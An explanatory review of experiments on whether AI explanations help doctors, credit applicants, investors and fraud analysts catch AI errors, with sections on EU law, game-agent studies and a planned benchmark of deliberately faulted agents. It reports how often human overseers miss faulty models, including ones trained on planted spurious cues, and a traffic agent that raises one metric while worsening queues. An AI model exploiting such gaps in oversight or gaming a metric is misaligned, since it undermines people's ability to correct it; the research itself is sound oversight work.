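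Researchers choose cases with an accepted answer, but a doctor often has to act before there is one. A patient with suspected pneumonia may recover after treatment even if the diagnosis was wrong. If a dermatologist decides a mole is harmless and doesn't remove it, a laboratory may never examine it. Without reliable feedback, a doctor can't easily learn which of the AI's explanations tend to accompany errors. A tool can also seem reliable because its mistakes stay hidden or take months to appear.

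### Patients and the public

None of these clinical experiments tested whether patients notice wrong advice. A patient who sees a heat map over the bones may not know that pneumonia affects the lungs, or may assume the AI has detected something doctors know about. The results from clinicians are therefore a poor guide to how patients would do. But if inexperienced radiologists rarely overcome a wrong suggestion, there is little reason to expect patients to do better on the same task.

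The closest evidence is Si and colleagues' experiment, which used claims about subjects other than medicine. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read Wikipedia passages did better than people who read ChatGPT's explanations. Sources might help patients too, but a medical article is useful only if the patient can understand it and tell whether it applies to them. For example, a passage about a drug's side effects may not mention that the dose matters.

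Patients have one advantage over a doctor reading a scan because they know their own history. Suppose a woman asks a language model why she feels dizzy, and the answer attributes it to a blood-pressure tablet she stopped taking last year. If the answer gives only "a side effect of your medication", she may accept it. If it names the tablet, she can reject the explanation without any medical training. But if the answer names a tablet she does take and is wrong that it causes dizziness, her history won't reveal the mistake, and she would have to check with a pharmacist or a reliable source.

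## What have studies of credit, investment and fraud found?

Most people who apply for credit know little about AI or lending, but they know their own income and debts. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether such knowledge lets people catch an algorithm's errors in *Credit where credit is due*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. They asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge decisions about credit cards. In one case, the algorithm ignored the applicant's income and so refused someone who earned £280,000 a year. Of the people who saw a list of all the applicant's data, 51% challenged this decision, compared with 31% of those who saw the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

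### Five credit applications

Participants imagined being the applicant in five scenarios. In each, they read a profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true, and a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know". The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for each right answer.

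The algorithm was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. Belton and colleagues built it from the FCA's credit records to predict whether a person would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly accepted one applicant and correctly rejected another, but the other three rejections were wrong:

- Wrong data: the lender's message listed a debt-collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none.
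- Overreliance on one fact: the algorithm rejected a person who earned £180,000 and used only 11% of their credit limit, solely because of one debt-collection account.
- Ignored income: the algorithm rejected the person who earned £280,000 because of a late payment and heavy use of their existing credit.

Anyone could find the wrong data by comparing two numbers, but to find the other two errors, participants had to judge for themselves whether the applicant was a good credit risk.

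The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four explanations. The data list showed all six facts the lender held, where each came from and the average for past applicants, with a note that the algorithm did not always consider everything. The feature list showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The combined list added sources and averages to the feature list. The fourth explanation added the algorithm's rule to the combined list. In the overreliance case, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt-collection accounts in the last 24 months.

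| Why the rejection was wrong | Data list | Feature list | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Overreliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

The table shows the share of people who challenged each wrong decision. In every group, at least 93% of people accepted each of the two correct decisions. Across all five decisions, people with the data list were right 82% of the time, and the other groups scored 3, 4 and 7 percentage points lower.

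Belton and colleagues conclude that the data list helped people challenge flawed logic but hindered them in spotting wrong data. With the list, people did between 6 and 20 points better on flawed logic, but at most two or three points worse on wrong data.

### How much the scores can show

Every group saw an explanation, because the researchers thought that asking people to judge a decision without one would be uninformative. The experiment can therefore rank the four explanations, but it can't show whether any of them was better than no explanation.

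The study also provides little evidence about false alarms. The one applicant whom the algorithm rightly rejected had four recent debt-collection accounts, an income of £21,117 and almost no unused credit. Few people would challenge that decision whatever explanation they saw, so this case could not show whether the rule made people more willing to accept rejections in general. A correctly rejected borderline applicant would have been a better test.

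The applicants were also invented, so nobody could observe whether they repaid. Belton and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own predictions, but they acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria and consider more than the risk of missed payments. A participant who thought a lender could reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt-collection account was not clearly mistaken. In the wrong-data case the error was clear, and people did well with every explanation.

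A real applicant may also need to say what went wrong. The lender warned that it would reconsider a decision only if the applicant gave a valid reason, and participants who challenged a decision chose their reason from a list. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 69% of the people who caught the wrong data with the data list also chose the right reason, compared with 80% of those who caught it with the feature list. Among people who caught the ignored income, 61% of those with the data list chose the right reason, compared with 41% of those with the feature list.

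Multiplying these by the shares who challenged the decision gives the proportion of each group who did both:

| Challenged the decision for the right reason | Data list | Feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 64% | 76% |
| Ignored income | 31% | 16% |

On this stricter measure, the feature list has a useful advantage for wrong data: about 12 points rather than 3. But only about one person in six could use it to identify the ignored income.

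### Why the rule made people worse

Belton and colleagues hypothesize that errors stand out less when people have more to read. In the wrong-data case, the incorrect number was one of six rows in the data list but the only row in the feature list. They also hypothesize that people who know how an algorithm works may check whether it followed its logic rather than whether that logic makes sense. In the overreliance case, the rule rejected anyone with more than 0.5 debt-collection accounts. The applicant had one, so the lender had followed its rule.

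The experiment wasn't designed to test either hypothesis, but the results for the rule favour the second. The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule, and seeing it lowered the share who challenged the overreliance error from 71% to 59%. Information overload could plausibly explain why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a visible price formula made people worse at correcting an inflated price for a flat. It is less plausible here, because the rule was a single short condition below a table with one row. The rule for the ignored income was much longer, with four conditions, but the share fell by only five percentage points.

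The data list may also have helped simply by repeating the applicant's £280,000 income beside the average of £43,166. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm had not used it. People shown those explanations could still see the income in the profile, but they had to notice that it was missing from the lender's message. Similarly, readers of a language model's reasoning found missing steps much harder to spot than contradictions. Repeating the income could explain why the data list did better than the other three explanations, but not why adding the rule did further harm.

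A lender could list all the data and mark which facts the algorithm ignored, which might help people find both kinds of error. Belton and colleagues did not test this, since even the combination they tested left out the unused facts.

### Confidence and understanding

Of the people who saw the data list, 72% said they would feel confident disagreeing with the algorithm, and the figure was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other groups. Belton and colleagues treat this as a gap between confidence and ability. But the question asked how confident people would feel disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", so they could report confidence even if they would rarely notice a reason to disagree.

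Another question gives clearer evidence of such a gap. About 78% of those who saw the rule agreed that they had enough information about how the lender made the decision, compared with 62% of the data-list group, yet those who saw the rule judged the decisions least accurately. In the groups with more detail, between 83% and 85% could identify the fact that mattered most to a decision, compared with 67% of the data-list group, but this did not help them see that the algorithm relied on too little information.

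### Investment advice

Investment advice is harder to check than a loan refusal, because a client's gains or losses don't reliably show whether the advice was sensible. A robo-adviser is a website that asks clients about their finances and recommends investments automatically. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, built a simplified robo-adviser for life-insurance plans and tested it in France. European rules require sellers to explain such recommendations by referring to the client's characteristics.

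Unlike the FCA experiment, this one included people who saw no explanation. Explanations based on the client's characteristics did not improve people's understanding or their ability to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. Explanations that relied more on text than on graphics made people trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment.

Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, studied real clients of a French robo-adviser. The program scores each client from 2 to 10 and recommends a matching portfolio, ranging from 70% in funds that protect capital for a score of 2 to 100% in shares for a score of 10. Across 4,645 savings contracts, they randomly assigned clients to see the recommendation alone or with a bar chart about the score. The chart did not significantly change how many clients accepted their recommended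 portfolio.

This result comes from real financial decisions, but it doesn't show whether clients caught errors. Overall acceptance could stay the same if the chart led some clients to reject unsuitable portfolios and others to accept suitable ones. The chart also described typical clients with the same score, not the individual client's answers. If a client who would need her money in two years entered twenty by mistake, she might notice that the typical client in her group invests for much longer than she plans to, but the chart would not show her the mistaken answer.

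One way to help novices is to give them some of an expert's knowledge. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, tested this with peer-to-peer lending, where people lend money to one another through a website. Non-experts chose investments with the help of an AI assistant, and some also had access to knowledge that experienced lenders had identified as important. Those with access relied on the assistant less when it was wrong, but their overall investment results did not improve. One reason may be that people who doubt an assistant still don't know which loan to choose instead.

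### Two tests with the same fraud analysts

Fraud analysts are not AI experts, but they know their task well. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three fraud analysts who review card payments for an online retailer. The retailer's AI model gives every payment a risk score, and the analysts review the payments for which the model is uncertain.

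The analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the score as well. They then reviewed 300 payments with each of three common explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter). All three methods listed the six facts that had most affected the score, with those that suggested fraud in red and those that suggested a legitimate payment in green.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with the same analysts and a more realistic design in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Half of the payments in the earlier test were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the new one, which matched the actual rate among reviewed payments. Analysts could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work, and they reviewed 500 payments in each condition.

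| What analysts saw | Correct, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Correct, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62% | 36% | 77% | 49% |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 82% | 49% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 81–83% | 38–41% |

The score made analysts less accurate in the 2021 test, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 test, the score made them more accurate and explanations added no further gain. The two results on explanations are closer than they appear, because Jesus and colleagues report that the 2021 gain from explanations was not statistically significant compared with the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant.

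Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. With a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the money that wrong decisions would cost, as a share of what the retailer would earn from perfect ones. With their assumptions about customers and penalties, this "percent dollar regret" is

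regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

Blocking a legitimate $100 payment costs $80, because the customer may give up on the purchase or stop using the shop. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. The 4 in the denominator represents the payment itself plus three times its value in expected future business. At these rates, missing 8 frauds costs as much as blocking 30 legitimate payments of the same size.

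Regret was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with explanations, but the difference was not significant. Explanations slowed analysts from 51 seconds per payment to between 58 and 67 seconds, depending on which of the three types they saw. The smallest increase, with LIME, was not significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed the analysts explanations made of randomly chosen facts, and others made of useless ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The analysts rated these explanations much worse than the real ones, so they could tell the difference, but their decisions were about as good with either. This is strong evidence that the analysts got little from the content of the real explanations, at least for these payments.

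Both studies have important limits. Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the comparisons. The later study also changed several things at once, so it's impossible to tell whether the fraud rate, the option to escalate or the analysts' extra experience caused the different results. With about 75 fraud cases in each condition, it could have missed a real fall in the share of fraud that analysts caught.

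The tests also measured how well analysts found fraud, not how well they found the model's errors. The retailer's system automatically approves most payments with low scores and rejects those with high ones, so the analysts mainly saw payments with scores in between, where the model made no firm prediction to overrule. An explanation might be more useful for finding a fraudulent payment that the model gave a low score, but analysts would rarely see one.

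### What the law expects from explanations

EU law treats an explanation partly as a way to challenge a decision. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's creditworthiness. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the company's automated assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to learn which of her personal data the company had used and how, in terms clear enough for her to contest the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

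The FCA experiment supports the idea that people can challenge wrong data if they know what a lender has on file. It also supports the court's view that revealing an algorithm is not enough, but for a different reason. The court was concerned that people would not understand a formula, whereas people in the experiment caught fewer errors when they saw the rules, even though the rules were written in plain words.

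Telling people how different data would have changed the outcome may have the same weakness. If a lender says it would have approved the application without the debt-collection account, an applicant who never had one will recognise the mistake. But if the account is real, the applicant learns that the lender followed its rule, but not that the rule left out their income of £180,000. None of the experiments above tested this kind of explanation for credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that explanations which highlight a few facts give power to the firms that produce them, and argues that firms should at least disclose how they generate these explanations.

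The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring but not fraud detection. Article 86 gives people harmed by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and overrule its output.

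These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86, which is in a separate chapter from Article 14, kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

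A lender that explained the "main elements" of a decision might well produce something like the FCA's feature list. People who saw that list were good at catching wrong data, but they challenged flawed logic less often than people who saw all the data. Explaining the AI's role may also be difficult. Every message in the FCA experiment stated that the algorithm only helped staff to find risky applications, but just 46% of the data-list group, and about 34% of those who saw the rule, chose the right description of its role. These low scores were partly due to the question, which offered two very similar answers.

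Article 14 concerns people such as loan officers, but none of these experiments tested them. The fraud analysts are the closest comparison, because they had the skill and authority to overrule the AI. Explanations still did not improve their decisions.

The UK doesn't specifically require lenders to explain how they use AI. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argue that Parliament should create a right to these explanations, partly because people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand. That argument doesn't depend on whether explanations help people catch errors. But the FCA already requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their messages lead to good outcomes for customers. A lender that asked only whether customers felt they had enough information would have chosen the version with the rule,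 which led to the worst judgements in the FCA experiment.

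## Which conditions of the game studies fail to hold in medicine and finance?

Explanations helped people find faults in some game agents but gave little help to dermatologists judging moles or analysts reviewing card payments. A difference between games and these fields matters here only if it changes how much an explanation helps.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe in *External Validity* that researchers often warn of "threats" to applying a result in a new setting but rarely state the assumptions under which it would apply. They suggest this is because warnings make researchers look careful, while stating assumptions invites criticism.

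### What transfer requires

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results New York wants to use, although New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, New York can reweight the results by age:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all age groups z

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y in Los Angeles when researchers give treatment x to people in age group z, and P\*(z) is that group's share of New Yorkers. The size of an effect follows the same rule:

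effect in the new setting = sum over z of (effect in z) × (share of z in the new setting)

Suppose the treatment helps 10 in 100 younger people and 30 in 100 older people. If half the people in Los Angeles are older, it helps 20 in 100 there. If three-quarters of New Yorkers are older, it should help 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 in 100.

For explanations, z can be a type of fault. In the Space Invaders experiment, the share of people who picked out the damaged agent rose by 33 percentage points. Suppose explanations raise detection by that much when a fault breaks a rule the reader knows, and by nothing otherwise. If one real fault in ten breaks such a rule, the gain in practice is

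0.1 × 33 + 0.9 × 0 = 3.3 points

Even in a sound experiment, a researcher who planted only rule-breaking faults would report a gain of 33 points, while a hospital would see a gain of about 3 points.

The shares in this example are invented, and assuming that explanations have no effect on catching the other faults may be too optimistic. If explanations made people 4 points worse at catching those faults, the total would be 3.3 − 3.6 = −0.3 points. A 4-point loss is plausible. In one experiment, dermatologists accepted an AI's wrong diagnoses 4.8 points more often when they saw explanations, although this difference could have been due to chance.

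The calculation also assumes that the gain for each type of fault is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this kind of assumption can fail, using an example in which people are grouped by language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If people in one city learn the language younger than people in the other, two people with the same skill in different cities may differ in age and respond differently. Reweighting by skill could then give the wrong answer.

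The label "breaks a rule the reader knows" could be misleading in the same way. The StarCraft players who looked for such faults had a long tutorial and at least ten minutes per decision. A doctor who sees an impossible output on a busy ward has neither, so explanations could help much less there, even with the same type of fault.

Seven conditions were common in the game experiments but are often missing in practice:

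| | Game experiments | Medicine and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | People know there is a fault | People don't know whether an output is wrong |
| Choice of fault | Researchers pick a fault that the explanation can reveal | Faults arise without anyone choosing them |
| Rules | Few, and people learn them beforehand | Many, with exceptions |
| Truth | The right answer is known from the start | The right answer comes late or never |
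| Time | Minutes per decision | Often about a minute or less |
| What people judge | A whole agent | One patient, payment or application |
| Stakes | A small payment at most | Health, money or a job |

### Knowing that there is a fault

Olson and colleagues told participants that one of the two Space Invaders agents had malfunctioning sensors. In the StarCraft experiment, Khanna and colleagues included examples of problems in the tutorial, such as a breach of the rules for buying troops. They chose the two decisions for review because both contained bugs, and they watched a live dashboard for signs that anyone had stopped paying attention. These conditions should make people find more faults than they would in ordinary use.

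In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious correlation they haven't been warned about. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data that has no real connection to the task. If every X-ray of a sick patient happens to carry one hospital's tag, a model may learn to recognise the tag instead of the disease.

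The researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some models relied on a spurious cue, and the researchers told only one of two groups that such cues might be present. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three explanations: heat maps, concept scores that showed how much the model relied on features named in advance, or a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

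| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective when people don't know what cue to look for.

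The medians suggest a slightly different reading, that the warning may have made people who saw concept scores more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart. It lowered their median ratings of both the flawed and the sound model by one point, so the gap between the models stayed the same. With heat maps, the warning changed neither median. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, however. People who saw only predictions and had a warning gave the flawed model a median rating one point higher than the sound one, so a one-point gap is weak evidence of insight.

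About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. This makes the result more worrying for non-experts, who are unlikely to be better at judging which cues to suspect.

A warning also gives people a reason to think errors are common, and most experiments make them common. In the experiment on moral reasoning, readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and in 15.5% of the unaltered ones. Suppose someone checks 1,000 AI outputs with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate:

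| | Half the outputs are wrong | One in 50 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that the person reports | 345 | 14 |
| Sound outputs that the person reports | 78 | 152 |
| Share of reports that are right | 82% | 8% |

When errors are rare, a supervisor would have to investigate about 12 reports to find one real error. That is still fewer than the 50 or so outputs they would have to check at random, but staff whose reports are wrong 11 times out of 12 may soon stop reporting anything.

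Under the signal detection model from the first section, a reader with the same sensitivity could raise their threshold for reporting an error until half of their reports were right, but they would then catch only about 7% of the errors. To catch more while keeping half of their reports right, they would need an explanation that makes wrong outputs look more different from sound ones.

The readers' rates might also change when errors become rare. A radiologist who has just seen 40 correct outputs in a row may look less carefully at the next one. None of the experiments above isolated this effect by changing only how often the AI was wrong.

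### Faults that the explanation can reveal

Olson and colleagues tried several ways of damaging their agent before choosing one that was hard to see in its play but easy to see in the explanations. Real faults aren't selected this way, so explanations probably help less in practice. Adebayo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this condition, because they compared explanations of visible and less visible faults.

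This part of their work had no human participants. They used models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. To create a fault, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image in one category. For the hand X-rays, they put a hospital's tag on the images of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as flawed if adding the same cue to other images switched its prediction to that category more than 85% of the time.

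Heat maps usually marked the tag when the image contained it and the flawed model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blur, and concept scores missed this even when the researchers tested for the blur by name. Unlike a tag, which occupies one small area, a blur changes the whole background without adding any object.

The heat maps also marked the tag when a sound model ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. They scored visual similarity on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For hand X-rays, the flawed model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, and the sound model's scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For dogs, the flawed model's maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 and the sound model's 0.73 to 0.81, so the scores barely distinguished the two models. A doctor who saw a bright tag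 on such a map could easily reject a sound model.

A heat map also can't show that the model relies on tags if the X-ray has no tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to request the map for the diagnosis they think it triggers. This is good advice for someone testing a suspicion, but a doctor can't choose patients whose X-rays contain the cue.

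Real medical models have had faults that would be hard to spot this way. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A heat map for such a model could mark the hip and look sensible.

Generated frames like those that worked in Space Invaders might also be less useful for medical scans. Olson and colleagues report that small objects, such as bullets, sometimes vanished from their frames, and they warn that this could matter more in other settings. It would matter on an X-ray, where the important feature may be a tumour a few millimetres wide. They also say frame quality depends on the amount of training data, which is almost unlimited for a video game but not for a rare disease.

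*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a method for comparing how well different types of explanation reveal them. But the method evaluates the explanations themselves, and a person may overlook information that an explanation contains.

### Rules, answers and time

Many of the StarCraft bugs broke a rule that participants had just learned. Medicine and finance have fewer such rules, which should make errors harder to catch. A patient can have pneumonia without a fever, and a person with a high income can default on a loan. Several experiments varied whether errors broke a clear rule, so the evidence for this condition is stronger than for any other. In the UK credit experiment, far more people challenged the decision based on wrong data than the one that ignored a high income. Readers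 of a language model's reasoning likewise found contradictions much more often than missing steps.

Everyone in both experiments saw an explanation, so the results show which errors people catch but don't measure how much explanations help with each type. The transport formula requires that measurement. The results do suggest that it is more useful to sort errors by how easy they are to check than by whether they occur in a game or in real life. For example, a wrong debt on a credit file is as easy to check as an impossible troop in StarCraft, and a poor strategy in StarCraft may be as hard to judge as an investment plan.

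The right answer is also easier to establish in a game. Researchers know which agent they damaged, and the effects of a bad move often appear within seconds. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a customer misses a payment, and never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They developed their review for people such as a carer deciding when to follow an AI system's advice about a grandparent. They say such decisions have no objective right answer, because only the carer knows how the grandparent behaves and several responses could turn out well. But to score participants, they had to use bugs with a definite right answer.

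It's less clear how much late feedback reduces detection, and none of the experiments above varied the delay. People who searched for faults in Space Invaders and StarCraft found some without getting any feedback on their answers while they worked. Late feedback probably does more harm over months of use, when staff could otherwise learn from their mistakes.

People also have less time in practice. The StarCraft players had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision, while the fraud analysts took about a minute per payment and the dermatologists looked at each image for less than ten seconds on average. Having less time should make explanations, especially long ones, less useful. But the experiments above don't measure how much less, because none of them varied the time limit while keeping the explanation the same.

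Not everyone outside the laboratory is in a hurry. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan can spend an evening on one letter, and a hospital can take months to evaluate a system before buying it.

### Judging an agent, a case or an explanation

People recognized the damaged Space Invaders agent by its motionless ship because they saw ten frames for each agent. In a single frame, the ship might have been still for some other reason. A doctor usually sees one explanation for one patient, and so is likely to miss a fault that shows up only as a pattern across patients.

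This condition can hold in medicine if a hospital combines explanations from many patients, as the CLIX-M checklist suggests. But this broader view isn't enough by itself. When Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge a whole model, as the game experiments did, those who weren't warned still didn't clearly reject the flawed model.

Many game experiments also ask people questions about the AI, such as what an agent's goal is or what move it will make next, instead of asking them to make decisions with it. Researchers call this a proxy task when it substitutes for the real task. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from a proxy task predict results from an actual decision.

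Participants saw photos of meals with one of two explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The explanation either showed four meals the AI considered similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted whether the AI would say that fat exceeded a certain share of the nutrients. In the actual task, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation.

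People trusted and preferred the similar meals in the proxy task, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient list in the actual task. Even in the actual task, though, they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw the similar meals. For example, a photo of churros with chocolate sauce appeared beside sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which made it obvious that the AI had confused the two.

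Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because a proxy task forces people to pay attention to the AI, while a person making a real decision is thinking about the meal and can ignore the explanation. They also found that asking people to think aloud in interviews may have led them to put more effort into the decision than they normally would. Participants in the StarCraft review likewise had to write down their reasons at every step, so the results may not apply to players who review an agent without such prompts.

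Pearl and Bareinboim discuss surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. Cholesterol may predict heart disease in one trial, but a new drug that lowers cholesterol in another way may not prevent as much disease. Understanding an AI agent may likewise be a surrogate for catching its errors. In the Pacman experiment, people who saw counterfactual frames understood the agents better but were no better at choosing which one should play for them.

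Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations of explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests the people who would use the system on the task they would use it for.
- Human-grounded evaluation tests people, often without special expertise, on a simplified task.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures some property of the explanation itself.

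"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that an evaluation should match the claim it supports. The game experiments are mostly human-grounded, meaning that they test people on simplified tasks, so they can support a claim that people can understand a type of explanation. A claim that the explanation helps fraud analysts requires a test with fraud analysts doing their real work. The test in which three analysts reviewed real payments came close to this standard, and explanations did not improve their decisions. Most of the clinical experiments fall between these two kinds of test, because they tested real clinicians but through web surveys with no patient waiting.

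### Reasons to expect some transfer

Researchers can change one thing at a time in a simplified experiment, as they did in the kitchen game, but not in a field study. A hospital could not let a deliberately faulty model diagnose real patients to see whether doctors notice. If a game experiment shows why an explanation helps, the reason may hold elsewhere even if the size of the benefit doesn't. One such reason is that people can compare an output with a rule or fact they already know.

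The review procedure may transfer better than any particular explanation. Khanna and colleagues mention its use in hospitals, emergency services, transport, and teams that combine people with unmanned vehicles. Together with Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis of 61 studies, this is good evidence that the procedure isn't limited to soldiers or games.

These reviews were originally designed to help people assess human decisions, so their use for that purpose is weaker evidence that they help people find an AI system's faults. A nurse at such a review can explain what she knew and answer follow-up questions, while an AI system's explanation may leave out what actually caused the error. The StarCraft experiment is more direct evidence, and participants still missed about three-quarters of the bugs.

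However, reviews after the event restore several of the missing conditions. Staff who meet once a month to discuss the AI's mistakes know that something went wrong, have more than a minute per case, can look at many cases together, and may know some patients' outcomes. They still couldn't expect the explanations to reveal every fault, but their situation is much closer to that of the StarCraft players than to that of a doctor with a patient waiting.

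Higher stakes might also make the results more likely to carry over, since people have more reason to check when a mistake would hurt someone. The payment experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues supports this for mazes, but its 50-cent bonus makes it weak evidence about decisions on cancer or a mortgage.

Professionals still take mental shortcuts when the stakes are high. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put medicine's diagnostic error rate at around 10–15%, and attribute about three-quarters of those errors to cognitive causes. High stakes can also make people more suspicious of the AI without making them more accurate. A doctor who fears missing a cancer may overrule the AI whenever it says a scan is clear, which would catch more of its errors but send many healthy patients for further tests.

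### A planned test with cooling systems and traffic lights

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would include more practical tasks than games. One planned agent would control the cooling of a data centre, and another the traffic lights at several junctions. The simplest task is still a small game in which an agent collects treasure on a grid of 36 squares.

Some of the planned faults don't involve mistakes in the code. A cooling agent trained on summer weather might have to work in winter, and a traffic agent trained on quiet roads might have to handle rush hour. Another traffic agent switches the lights back and forth, which increases the number of cars passing per second but makes the queues longer. These faults would test explanations on problems that are harder to recognise than an impossible troop or a missing ship.

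The benchmark would measure how well someone can repair the agent with the help of an explanation:

repair score = (performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

The score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the broken agent earns 40 points, a sound one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 85, the repair has recovered 45 of the 60 lost points, so the score is 0.75. Rachum and colleagues would then subtract the score reached without an explanation. If that was 0.60, they would credit the explanation with only 0.15. This comparison would avoid a weakness of several human experiments, which had no group without explanations. In a further condition, they would state the fault in plain words to measure how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair rather than finding the cause.

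Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one type of explanation will make repairs worse for at least one fault, because the explanation confidently points to something true that isn't the cause. Such a result would be evidence against assuming that accurate explanations are harmless.

The main limitation is that AI coding agents would do the repairs instead of people. Using agents is much cheaper and would let the researchers run every combination of fault and explanation at least six times. But the agents could read the source code, run experiments and retrain the system, and they would know from the start that something was broken. They would have far more technical knowledge and access than a doctor or a loan officer. The benchmark would be functionally-grounded on Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels because no people would take part, even though its tasks resemble practical ones.

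Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the benchmark as a filter, not a substitute for human studies. They suggest comparing the AI's verdicts with those of about 12 people who know software engineering. They also argue that an explanation that fails to help the AI is unlikely to help a person, but this needs testing too. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, only the video explanation clearly beat guessing for every goal, and a coding agent that works mainly with text might get less from a video than a person does.

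The benchmark has not yet had its first trial. Even a successful trial would mainly concern engineers who repair AI systems. It would not show whether a doctor who can't change the system would notice that it needs repair.
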